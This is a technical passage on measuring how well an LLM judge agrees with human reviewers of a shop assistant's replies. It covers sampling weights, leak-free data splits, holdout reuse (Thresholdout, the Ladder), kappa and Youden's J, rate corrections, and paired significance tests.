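Here *a*ᵢ is 1 if the judge and the reviewer agree on reply *i* and 0 if they don't, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that reply *i* was sampled. Suppose the judge passes 1,600 replies in a week and fails 400. Reviewers label all 400 failures and a random 80 of the passes, without knowing which are which. They agree with the judge on 280 of the failures and 72 of the passes, which is 73% of the replies they label. But each sampled pass represents 20 passes, so the estimated agreement for the whole week is (280 + 72 × 20) / 2,000 = 86%.

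The weighted estimate is less precise than one from a plain random sample of 480 replies. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is about 2.6 points here, compared with 1.4 for the random sample. Weighting also cannot account for replies that had no chance of selection. It doesn't work for ordinary corrections either, because nobody knows how likely a reviewer was to notice each mistake.

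Published validation samples are often uneven too. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had judges rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text expressed a set of facts. Most texts were good, so they used early scores from one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to find enough bad ones for people to label. Only 47% of the 540 labelled texts came from the group with the top score, although DeepSeek and another judge, Kimi K3, both gave the top score to 70% of all texts. The agreement figures therefore apply to a harder mix of texts than the full set. Choosing texts by DeepSeek's scores may also have included unusually many of DeepSeek's mistakes, which would make it look worse than the other judges.

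### Five sets of labelled replies

The shop needs labelled replies for several jobs, and a reply that has done one job is often useless for another.

| Set | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training corrections | Verdicts from the reviewers' weekly work | Updating the judge |
| Development set | Labelled replies kept out of the updates | Choosing between versions |
| Audit sample | New replies drawn at random and labelled blind | Estimating agreement on real traffic |
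| Anchor set | Fixed replies with fixed labels | Checking at intervals whether the judge itself has changed |
| Regression set | Replies whose verdicts reviewers corrected earlier | Checking that old mistakes stay fixed |

The regression set can share replies with the training corrections, since it checks whether the judge still applies those corrections. A drop from 98% to 90% on this set would be a good reason to stop a release. The other three sets should not overlap with the corrections or with one another.

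When an audit uncovers mistakes, reviewers should correct similar replies from ordinary traffic and leave the audited replies uncorrected. The next version should then be tested on a new audit sample.

### Splitting the replies without leaks

Assigning individual replies to sets at random isn't enough, because replies from the same conversation share a customer, an order and a problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, faced a similar overlap when they tuned judges to find facts missing from doctors' notes. Several notes described the same consultation and shared its transcript, so the researchers kept all the notes from each consultation in the same set.

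The choice of grouping can affect the result. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune the prompts of a model that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They kept all questions about the same source article in one set. On 500 test questions, the tuned prompts raised the average score by 0.079 on a 0-to-1 scale. On 96 new questions about the training articles, the gain was 0.112, so splitting an article's questions across sets would probably have made the prompts look somewhat better than they were.

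A hash function makes such groups easy to maintain. It turns an ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used one to assign three quarters of its documents to training a judge and one quarter to validation. The shop could do the same with conversation IDs, and a second review of an old conversation would automatically go into the same set as the first.

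For a test of the next version, the shop can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date. The judge learns from replies sent before that date and faces replies sent after it, as it will in use.
2. Keep each conversation whole. If one runs past the cut-off, leave it with the earlier replies.
3. Search for near-duplicates across the cut-off by comparing wording or embeddings, and read the closest pairs.
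4. Block the IDs of the test conversations from the judge's memory, and log which stored cases it retrieves during the test.

Near-duplicates are common because customers have the same problems and the assistant reuses its phrasing. When comparing versions on the development set, the shop should remove the matching corrections from training. It should leave matches in place for the audit sample, since repetition is part of real traffic. Suppose 60 of 200 audited replies closely match a stored correction, and the judge gets 57 of them right, along with 98 of the other 140. Its agreement is 77.5% overall but 70% on replies without a match. The shop should report both figures, because the overall figure is a better forecast for next week if traffic is just as repetitive, and the lower one is a better guide to how the judge handles unfamiliar replies.

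Blocking a test reply from retrieval doesn't remove details that have already reached the judge's guidelines or instructions. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, training questions with their answers and sources made up nearly half the words in the best prompts. This didn't help much, as the prompts gained only 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about the same as on unfamiliar topics. Several of the stored answers also didn't match the official ones. A judge might make better use of such notes, so the shop should search its guidelines and instructions for wording from the test replies.

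### What happens when a team reuses a test set

Even a perfectly separated test set becomes less trustworthy as a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the shop tests on 100 replies and the judge's true rate of agreement with reviewers is 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the shop tries 50 versions, all with the same true rate and with independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, showing 89% agreement instead of 80%.

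When versions share many of their errors, as GEPA's candidates do, an easy test set raises all their scores together and leaves less room for one to stand out. If *ρ* is the correlation between the chance errors in their scores, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*):

| Versions tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, *ρ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
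| 10 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 9.0 points | 4.5 points |

Quadrupling the number of test replies also halves the inflation.

Lumer and colleagues' results look much like this. GEPA used 24 validation questions to choose the best of seven candidates. The winner gained 0.202 on those questions but 0.079 on the 500 test questions. Luck can explain much of the difference, because an average gain over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065, judging by how much the gains varied in the larger test. Memorised answers can't explain much of it, because the validation questions came from different articles than the training questions. In two repeat searches, the differences between validation and test gains were 0.160 and 0.034.

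The problem can get worse when results from the test set shape the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with simulated data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave 20,000 cases 10,000 random attributes each and assigned labels by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. They used half the cases for training and the other half as a holdout (labelled data kept back for testing). They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half. The combination appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves but was no better than chance on fresh data. Although they had used the holdout only to check attributes one at a time, that was enough to make its accuracy estimate unreliable.

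### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the team and the holdout and gives away as little about it as possible. The team sets a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*, and can use its development set for comparison. The steps are:

1. Thresholdout adds random noise to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. The team submits a version of the judge, and Thresholdout computes its agreement on the development set and on the holdout.
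3. It compares the gap between these two figures with the working threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the gap is no larger, it reports the development figure, so the team learns only that the two figures are close.
5. If the gap is larger, it reports the holdout figure with a little noise added. It then reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the working threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

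The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is 2*σ* for the working threshold, 4*σ* for the comparison and *σ* for the reported figure.

Suppose *T* is 4 points and the noise is small. If a version scores 84% on the development set and 82% on the holdout, Thresholdout returns 84%. If a version scores 90% on the development set and 81% on the holdout, Thresholdout returns a number close to 81% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise hides the effect of any single holdout reply, so the team can't adapt its versions to particular replies. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

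The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than the shop will ever have. Suppose the shop wants every answer to be within 5 points of the truth, with 95% probability, over 50 versions and a budget of five. The theorem requires about 25 million labelled replies. A fresh random sample of 1,520 replies for each version would give the same assurance by a standard bound, with 76,000 labels in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.

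Looser settings don't make a small test set workable either. If the development set and the holdout have 100 replies each, their scores will differ by more than 4 points about half the time by chance alone, even for a version that hasn't overfitted, and these differences would soon use up the budget. The shop can still follow the principle by using the development set to choose versions and looking at the reserved labels as rarely as possible.

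### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many versions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder announces a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. In its original form, the organiser fixes the required margin in advance and the Ladder rounds scores to multiples of it. A later variant in the same paper works out the margin from the data:

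1. Mark each test item 1 if the new version gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and do the same for the best version so far.
2. Subtract one list from the other and compute the standard deviation *s* of the differences.
3. Announce the new error rate if it is lower than the old one by more than *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items. Otherwise repeat the old one.

Suppose the shop's best version disagrees with reviewers on 20 of 100 replies. A new version fixes seven of these and breaks three others, so it disagrees on 16. This four-point drop exceeds the required margin of about 3.2 points, so the Ladder reports the improvement. If the new version had fixed six and broken four, the Ladder would have repeated the old figure of 20%, and the shop would not have learned that the new version's disagreement rate was 18%.

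Blum and Hardt tested the rule against an attacker who submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 50 random submissions and 100 yes-or-no items, the combined answers would score about 65% on those items and 50% on any others. In their simulations with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's were only slightly off.

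An improvement reported by the Ladder can still be due to chance. If ten verdicts change and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, at least seven will help about 17% of the time. The Ladder also does not report how much worse a bad version is, so a team needs a development set to diagnose problems.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

Real competitions often show less overfitting than these examples suggest. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and the final ranking used 8,400 others. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the final items than on the leaderboard items, whereas overfitting would have made them do worse. Blum and Hardt chose those 50 by their final scores, which slightly favours that result, but the differences were small.

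They found that the best submissions tended to fail on the same items, which limits how much selection can inflate a score. They also suggest that people effectively follow the Ladder when they use a test set only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best. Both explanations could apply to the shop. But a score based on 3,600 items has only a sixth of the standard error of one based on 100, so the contest offers little reassurance about a small test set.

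Recent evidence on prompts is mixed. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes an automatic loop that refined prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. Agreement between different prompts was nearly the same on the 150 notes used for refinement as on 150 others scored only once. There was no human answer key to overfit, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

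Fox and colleagues' tests are closer to the shop's problem, although their answer key came from facts they had removed from notes, not from human verdicts. In an early search, GEPA selected a judge prompt using notes from 22 consultations. The prompt raised false alarms on two of the 22 complete notes (9%), within the 10% limit. On unseen notes, it raised them on 49 of 224 (22%). With only 22 complete notes, a prompt could easily meet the limit by luck.

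Their final experiment used 45 consultations to propose new prompts, 20 to choose between them and 47 for the test. They measured how often a judge scored a note with a missing fact below the complete version of the same note. One new prompt did 5.2 points better than the original prompt it replaced on the consultations used for choosing, but 2.3 points worse on the test. Another improved by 7.3 points on the consultations used for choosing, but by only 0.4 on the test. Neither the 5.2-point nor the 7.3-point gain was statistically significant. On the test set, three runs of one of the original judges ranged from 53% to 65%, so rerunning an unchanged judge could easily raise its score by more than either search did.

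Small development sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two series of prompt changes each scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but their results on 120 held-out items differed by more than eight points. So a team with 24 labels may pick the worse version even without overfitting, because its set is too small to show which is better.

### Two judges tuned on human labels

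Kochelka and colleagues tuned their judge's prompt with DeepSeek on the 540 labelled texts, then froze it and labelled another 108. They ran five judge configurations with this prompt on both sets and measured weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most heavily:

| Judge | Tuning texts (540) | Held-out texts (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
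| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues take DeepSeek's fall as a sign of overfitting. This is plausible because the prompt was written around DeepSeek's mistakes and the other judges showed no similar fall, which suggests that the new texts weren't simply harder. Noise between runs doesn't explain the fall either, since two more runs of DeepSeek on the 540 texts gave 0.592 and 0.568. But the held-out set has only 108 texts. The share on which DeepSeek gave exactly the human score fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, a difference of about seven texts, which could be chance. A few large disagreements may account for much of the fall in kappa.

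The held-out labels were still worth collecting. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models write less faithfully when they are given false facts. False facts lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points on the five-point scale in DeepSeek's scores and by 0.049 in Kimi's. A team that had relied on DeepSeek would have reported an effect more than three times as large as one that had relied on Kimi.

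Minder and colleagues' judge decided whether to accept short comments that a language model had written on documents. Six co-authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments, and an AI agent working with the authors then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times. The judge's agreement with the reviewers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with peaks of up to 0.62, and it ended up matching about 80% of their accept-or-reject decisions.

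However, kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, the best of 50 would be about 0.11 above the average. The rise of 0.18 is larger, so the judge probably improved, but by an uncertain amount. With 83 comments, the standard error of the final kappa is about 0.10, and on the quarter set aside for validation it would be about 0.20. Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative, because reviewers were still adding and discussing reviews while the prompt was changing.

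They guarded against some of this by testing one change at a time, ignoring small movements in kappa, and rejecting edits that led to the right score for the wrong reason. The shop could also average several runs of each version to reduce the noise between runs, but it would need more labels to reduce the error that comes from having only 83 comments.

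## Measuring agreement and its uncertainty

A blind audit sample gives the shop two verdicts on each reply, one from a reviewer and one from the judge. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of replies on which the two verdicts match. Percent agreement can be high even when the judge is useless. If 5% of the assistant's replies are bad, a judge that passes everything misses every bad reply but still agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time.

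### Error rates, kappa and Youden's J

It helps to look at bad and good replies separately. Take "not acceptable" as the positive class, meaning the thing the judge is supposed to detect. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of bad replies that the judge fails. Specificity is the share of good replies that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. Youden's J combines them:

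J = TPR − FPR = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything, fails everything or tosses a coin. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) lists other names for J, including net detection rate and informedness, and notes that its value is the same whichever class counts as positive.

Cohen's kappa starts from percent agreement and takes out the agreement expected by chance:

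κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if two raters assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. If reviewers fail 5% of replies and the judge fails 14%, *P*ₑ is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86, or about 82%.

Because *P*ₑ depends on how common bad replies are, kappa does too. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and the shop tests it on two samples of 1,000 replies:

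| | 500 bad replies | 50 bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies failed | 450 | 45 |
| Good replies wrongly failed | 50 | 95 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge is equally good at telling bad replies from good ones in both samples, but kappa falls by almost half. A shop whose assistant improved could see this drop and wrongly conclude that its judge had got worse. The lower kappa does reflect a practical problem, though. In the second sample, only 45 of the 140 replies the judge failed are bad, so a reviewer who reads them will find that about two in three are fine.

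J gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and no false alarms has the same J as the first judge, 0.8. In the second sample, it would miss ten bad replies and raise no false alarms, compared with the first judge's five misses and 95 false alarms. The shop should therefore report both error rates beside J. J also stays constant only if the bad replies remain equally easy to spot. When an assistant improves, its crude mistakes may disappear first, and the judge may catch a smaller share of the subtle ones that remain.

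### Scales and groups of raters

When scores have an order, such as 1 to 5, a judge that gives 4 where the reviewer gave 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives 1. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the judge scored *i* and the reviewer scored *j*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so the penalty for scoring a 5 as a 1 is four times as large as for scoring it as a 4. With quadratic weights, it is 16 times as large. A team needs to report which weights it used, since the two can give quite different figures for the same verdicts.

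Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement, because a judge that always scores half a point too low can still correlate perfectly with people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Of the 36 models whose scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the average human score, nine failed a test based on kappa.

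Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for gaps, which suits a shop where different reviewers work on different days:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool. Alpha measures how consistently a group labels, and a group can be consistently wrong. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, a paper on evaluation at Meta, Luo and Gao (2026) point out that raters may become less consistent while their labels get better. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are bad, and reviewers A and B at first pass all of them. They agree on every reply and are right on 80. After training, each catches 15 of the bad replies, including 11 that both catch. They now agree on only 92 replies, but each is right on 95.

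| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | On what share of these replies do the two verdicts match? |
| Sensitivity | What share of bad replies does the judge catch? |
| Specificity | What share of good replies does it pass? |
| Youden's J | How well do its verdicts separate bad replies from good ones? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance, given this mix of replies? |
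| Weighted kappa | The same, for ordered scores, with larger gaps counting more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How consistently does a group of raters label? |

### Correcting the rate that a judge reports

Most teams want a judge so that they can track a number such as the share of bad replies each week. The share that the judge fails is a biased estimate of it. If *p* is the true share of bad replies, the judge fails TPR × *p* of all replies correctly and FPR × (1 − *p*) wrongly. Adding these gives the rate it reports, *y*:

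*y* = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p* = FPR + J × *p*

An evaluator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 reports a true rate of 5% as 14%. Changes in the true rate are also multiplied by J, which is 0.8 here. If the shop cuts bad replies from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only four points, from 18% to 14%.

Solving for *p* gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*y* − FPR) / J

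For the reported 14%, this is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give its approximate standard error:

SE² = [ *y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / J²

The judge scores *n* replies, and people label *m*₀ good replies and *m*₁ bad ones to estimate the judge's error rates. Because the variance is divided by J², a weak judge gives a less precise estimate. Halving J would double the standard error even if nothing else changed.

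Correcting the judge's failure rate for its errors can give a less precise estimate than using the reviewers' labels alone. Suppose the judge fails 14% of 2,000 replies in a week, and reviewers label a random 200 of them. They find ten bad replies, of which the judge failed nine, and 190 good ones, of which it passed 171. The corrected estimate of the share of bad replies is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. The reviewers' labels alone also give 5%, with an interval of about three points either way. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-positive rate.

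Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. With plenty of labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it does so if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 0.85, it never does. They tested seven judges against people's votes on which of two chatbots had answered better, and human labels alone would have been more precise for all seven.

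In one reported case, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide. That case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge had approved half the answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

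*p* = *h* + λ(*y* − *y*ₗ)

where *h* is the share of labelled replies that people call bad, *y*ₗ is the share of those same replies that the judge fails, and λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge adds nothing, λ is zero and the human labels stand. In the shop's example the interval narrows from about 3.0 to 2.7 points either way, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts add fairly little to 200 human ones.

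PPI++ requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of the traffic being measured. Rogan–Gladen also works when the share of bad replies has changed since people labelled the sample, as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same. So the shop should use PPI++ in weeks when it has a fresh audit sample, and Rogan–Gladen in the weeks between.

### When the error rates change

The estimates for those in-between weeks depend on sensitivity and specificity staying the same, and even small changes matter. If the judge's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 12% without the shop noticing, a true rate of 5% produces a reported rate of 15.9% and a corrected rate of 7.4%, so the shop would think that bad replies had increased by almost half.

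Luo and Gao say that a team must re-estimate J after any change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the reference labels, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. A learned evaluator changes with every update, so the team needs separate error-rate estimates for each version.

The assumption can also fail when one judge compares two assistants. Suppose 10% of replies are bad from both the old assistant and the new one, but the new one's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge catches only 60% of its bad replies, compared with 90% of the old one's. The judge fails 18% of the old assistant's replies and 15% of the new one's. If the shop corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the old assistant, it estimates that 10% of the old assistant's replies and about 6% of the new one's are bad, and wrongly concludes that the new assistant is better.

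Fiedler found differences of this size in real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. On mathematics the gap was smaller, 0.40 against 0.52, and the estimates were much more reliable. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing any correction. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, the team should not share the correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

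### Comparing the judge with people

A kappa of 0.6 could be excellent for judging tone and poor for checking refund amounts, so the shop also needs to know how well people agree with one another. Han and colleagues turn this comparison into a z-score:

*z* = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

Here κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three human annotators, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the annotators. A judge counts as "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1. Of the 54 models tested, 23 qualified, and another four scored above 1.

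Three annotators form only three pairs, which makes σ very unstable. If the shop's three pairs have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.78 gets a *z* of about −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the same judge gets about −0.2 and passes. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the reported human average of 0.801, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 gets a *z* of −0.04. The raw kappas, with intervals, are more informative than the z-score.

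Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask more directly whether a judge could stand in for a person. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. With the shop's reviewers it goes as follows:

1. Leave out reviewer A. For each reply, count how many of the other reviewers gave the same verdict as the judge, and how many gave the same verdict as A.
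2. Credit the judge with the reply if its count is at least as high as A's. Credit A if A's count is at least as high as the judge's. A tie credits both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share of credits is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin ε.
4. Do the same for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the reviewers.

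The margin ε allows for people costing more than a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A margin of 0.2 is generous. On 100 replies, a judge would pass even if it did worse than each of three experts on 15, better on five and equally well on 80. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for the price the team had in mind, and a team should choose ε before seeing the results.

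On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. Results varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model tested passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The shop should therefore test its judge separately on policy, accuracy and tone.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, or at least a good share of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement and needs three human labels per item, which can come from anyone. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if the reviewers'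 alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and alpha may fall by 0.04.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with 100 items, a judge better than the annotators passed 88% of the time, while a worse one passed less than 5%.

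Neither test can compensate for poor labels. When annotators barely agree, the allowed loss of agreement grows, and there is little agreement to lose. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend running the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

### Why other LLM judges can't replace the reviewers

Human labels are expensive, but agreement among several LLM judges is not a reliable substitute for them, because the judges' mistakes are not independent. Models learn from overlapping data and go through similar training, so they may all, for instance, pass an accurate reply that customers find cold.

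Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five models and three people rated each answer, and the researchers computed the average correlation within and between the two groups:

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
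| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. They did much better on task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements. Averaging the judges' ratings moved the result towards what the judges had in common, but no closer to the human ratings. Five judges on one benchmark is a small sample, but the study also found that judges agreed with one another far more than with people in a test of 14 models on medical questions.

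The study also shows how much an unequal comparison can overstate a judge's agreement with people. On task quality, comparing each judge with the average of the three people raises its correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the 0.474 between individual people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. The held-out person was still closer to that average than the typical judge was.

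### Comparing two versions on the same replies

To decide whether an update helped, the shop should run the old and new judges on the same labelled replies. Suppose it has 200. The old judge agrees with reviewers on 150 (75%) and the new one on 160 (80%). The new judge corrects 22 of the old one's errors but gets 12 replies wrong that the old one got right. The other 166 replies, on which both are right or both are wrong, don't help show which judge is better.

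If the judges were equally good, each of the 34 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a break. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. With *b* fixes and *c* breaks, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (22 − 12)² / 34 = 2.94

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09, and an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.12. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.7 to 10.7 points. The new judge may well be better, but the test on 200 replies doesn't establish that. The *p*-value also assumes that the shop chose this version before testing it, and would be misleading for the best of many versions tried on the same replies.

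Overall agreement can rise even as the judge gets worse at catching bad replies. Suppose 40 of the 200 replies are bad. On the good replies, the new judge fixes 20 verdicts and breaks two. On the bad ones, it fixes two and breaks ten. Specificity rises by 11 points, but sensitivity falls by 20, so J drops by almost nine points while agreement rises by five. The exact *p*-value for the bad replies alone is 0.04, so the evidence that the judge has got worse at catching them is stronger than the evidence that it has improved overall. The shop should run the test on bad and good replies separately before it adopts the update.

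### Conversations, repeated runs and sample size

McNemar's test treats the replies as independent, but replies from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. A clustered bootstrap allows for this. If the 200 replies come from 50 conversations, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 conversations at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take both judges' verdicts on every reply in those conversations and compute the difference in agreement.
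3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Fiedler likewise resamples whatever unit the evaluation was built on and keeps the compared verdicts paired. For a corrected rate, the labelled replies and those scored only by the judge must be resampled separately so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both.

The effect can be large. If each conversation has four replies and the gains within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The interval for the five-point gain would then run from about −3 to 13 points.

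To allow for differences between runs, the shop can average several runs for each reply and bootstrap the averages. Extra runs help less than extra replies. If agreement is 80% and a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs, the standard error on 200 independent replies is 2.8 points with one run and 2.6 with three, and it stays above 2.4 however many runs are added. If the shop uses a single run in production, it should also report the agreement of single runs, since a majority vote over three may have higher agreement.

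The number of labels needed depends on the question. These figures assume independent replies, and the last two give an 80% chance of a significant result when the gain is real:

| Aim | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement near 80%, to within 5 points | About 250 |
| Agreement near 80%, to within 2.5 points | About 980 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, to within 5 points | About 140 bad replies |
| Detecting a 5-point gain when the versions differ on 17% of replies | About 530 |
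| Detecting a 2-point gain when they differ on 17% | About 3,300 |

If only 5% of replies are bad, finding 140 of them takes about 2,800 random replies. Labelling extra replies that the judge failed finds bad ones faster, but only those the judge caught. Estimating sensitivity also requires finding the bad replies it passed, which are rare. For the last two rows, the number of replies needed is approximately 7.85*ψ*/*δ*², where *ψ* is the share of replies on which exactly one version is right and *δ* is the gain to be detected. For a given gain, comparing two versions therefore takes fewer replies when they seldom differ.

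### Ten test questions for a drug-discovery judge

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* describes a careful study, but the study had too few test items to show whether its judge had improved. The judge scores answers from ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant for chemists, on completeness, relevancy, structural clarity and staying within scope. Five experts scored 30 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each dimension, and rated five of them twice. They gave the same score the second time in 82% of cases.

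Agreement among the experts, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.63 for completeness but between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three dimensions. Pooling all four dimensions gave 0.54, above their average, because differences between the dimensions add variation that raters easily agree on. Reporting only the pooled figure would hide how unreliable the references were for three of the four dimensions.

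The experts' majority labels for relevancy and structural clarity included no negative examples, so these 30 answers cannot be used to test whether the judge would recognise an irrelevant or badly organised answer. Kappa was low for both criteria even though exact matches were common. In the extreme case where every reference label is the same, kappa is zero no matter how many verdicts match.

The researchers ran each candidate judge three times and found that consistency wasn't the main problem. Fleiss's kappa between runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. They chose Gemini. Its alignment score on the ten test answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after they added examples to its prompt. The score gives full credit for an exact match and half credit for a half-point difference.

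Ten answers with four scores each make 40 scores, so the judge's total credit rose from 32 to about 34.5, a net gain of five half-point steps. The four scores for one answer are not independent, so a test should count answers rather than scores. Even if the five steps came from five different answers and no answer got worse, an exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. Any other pattern of gains and losses among the ten answers would give weaker evidence on that test.

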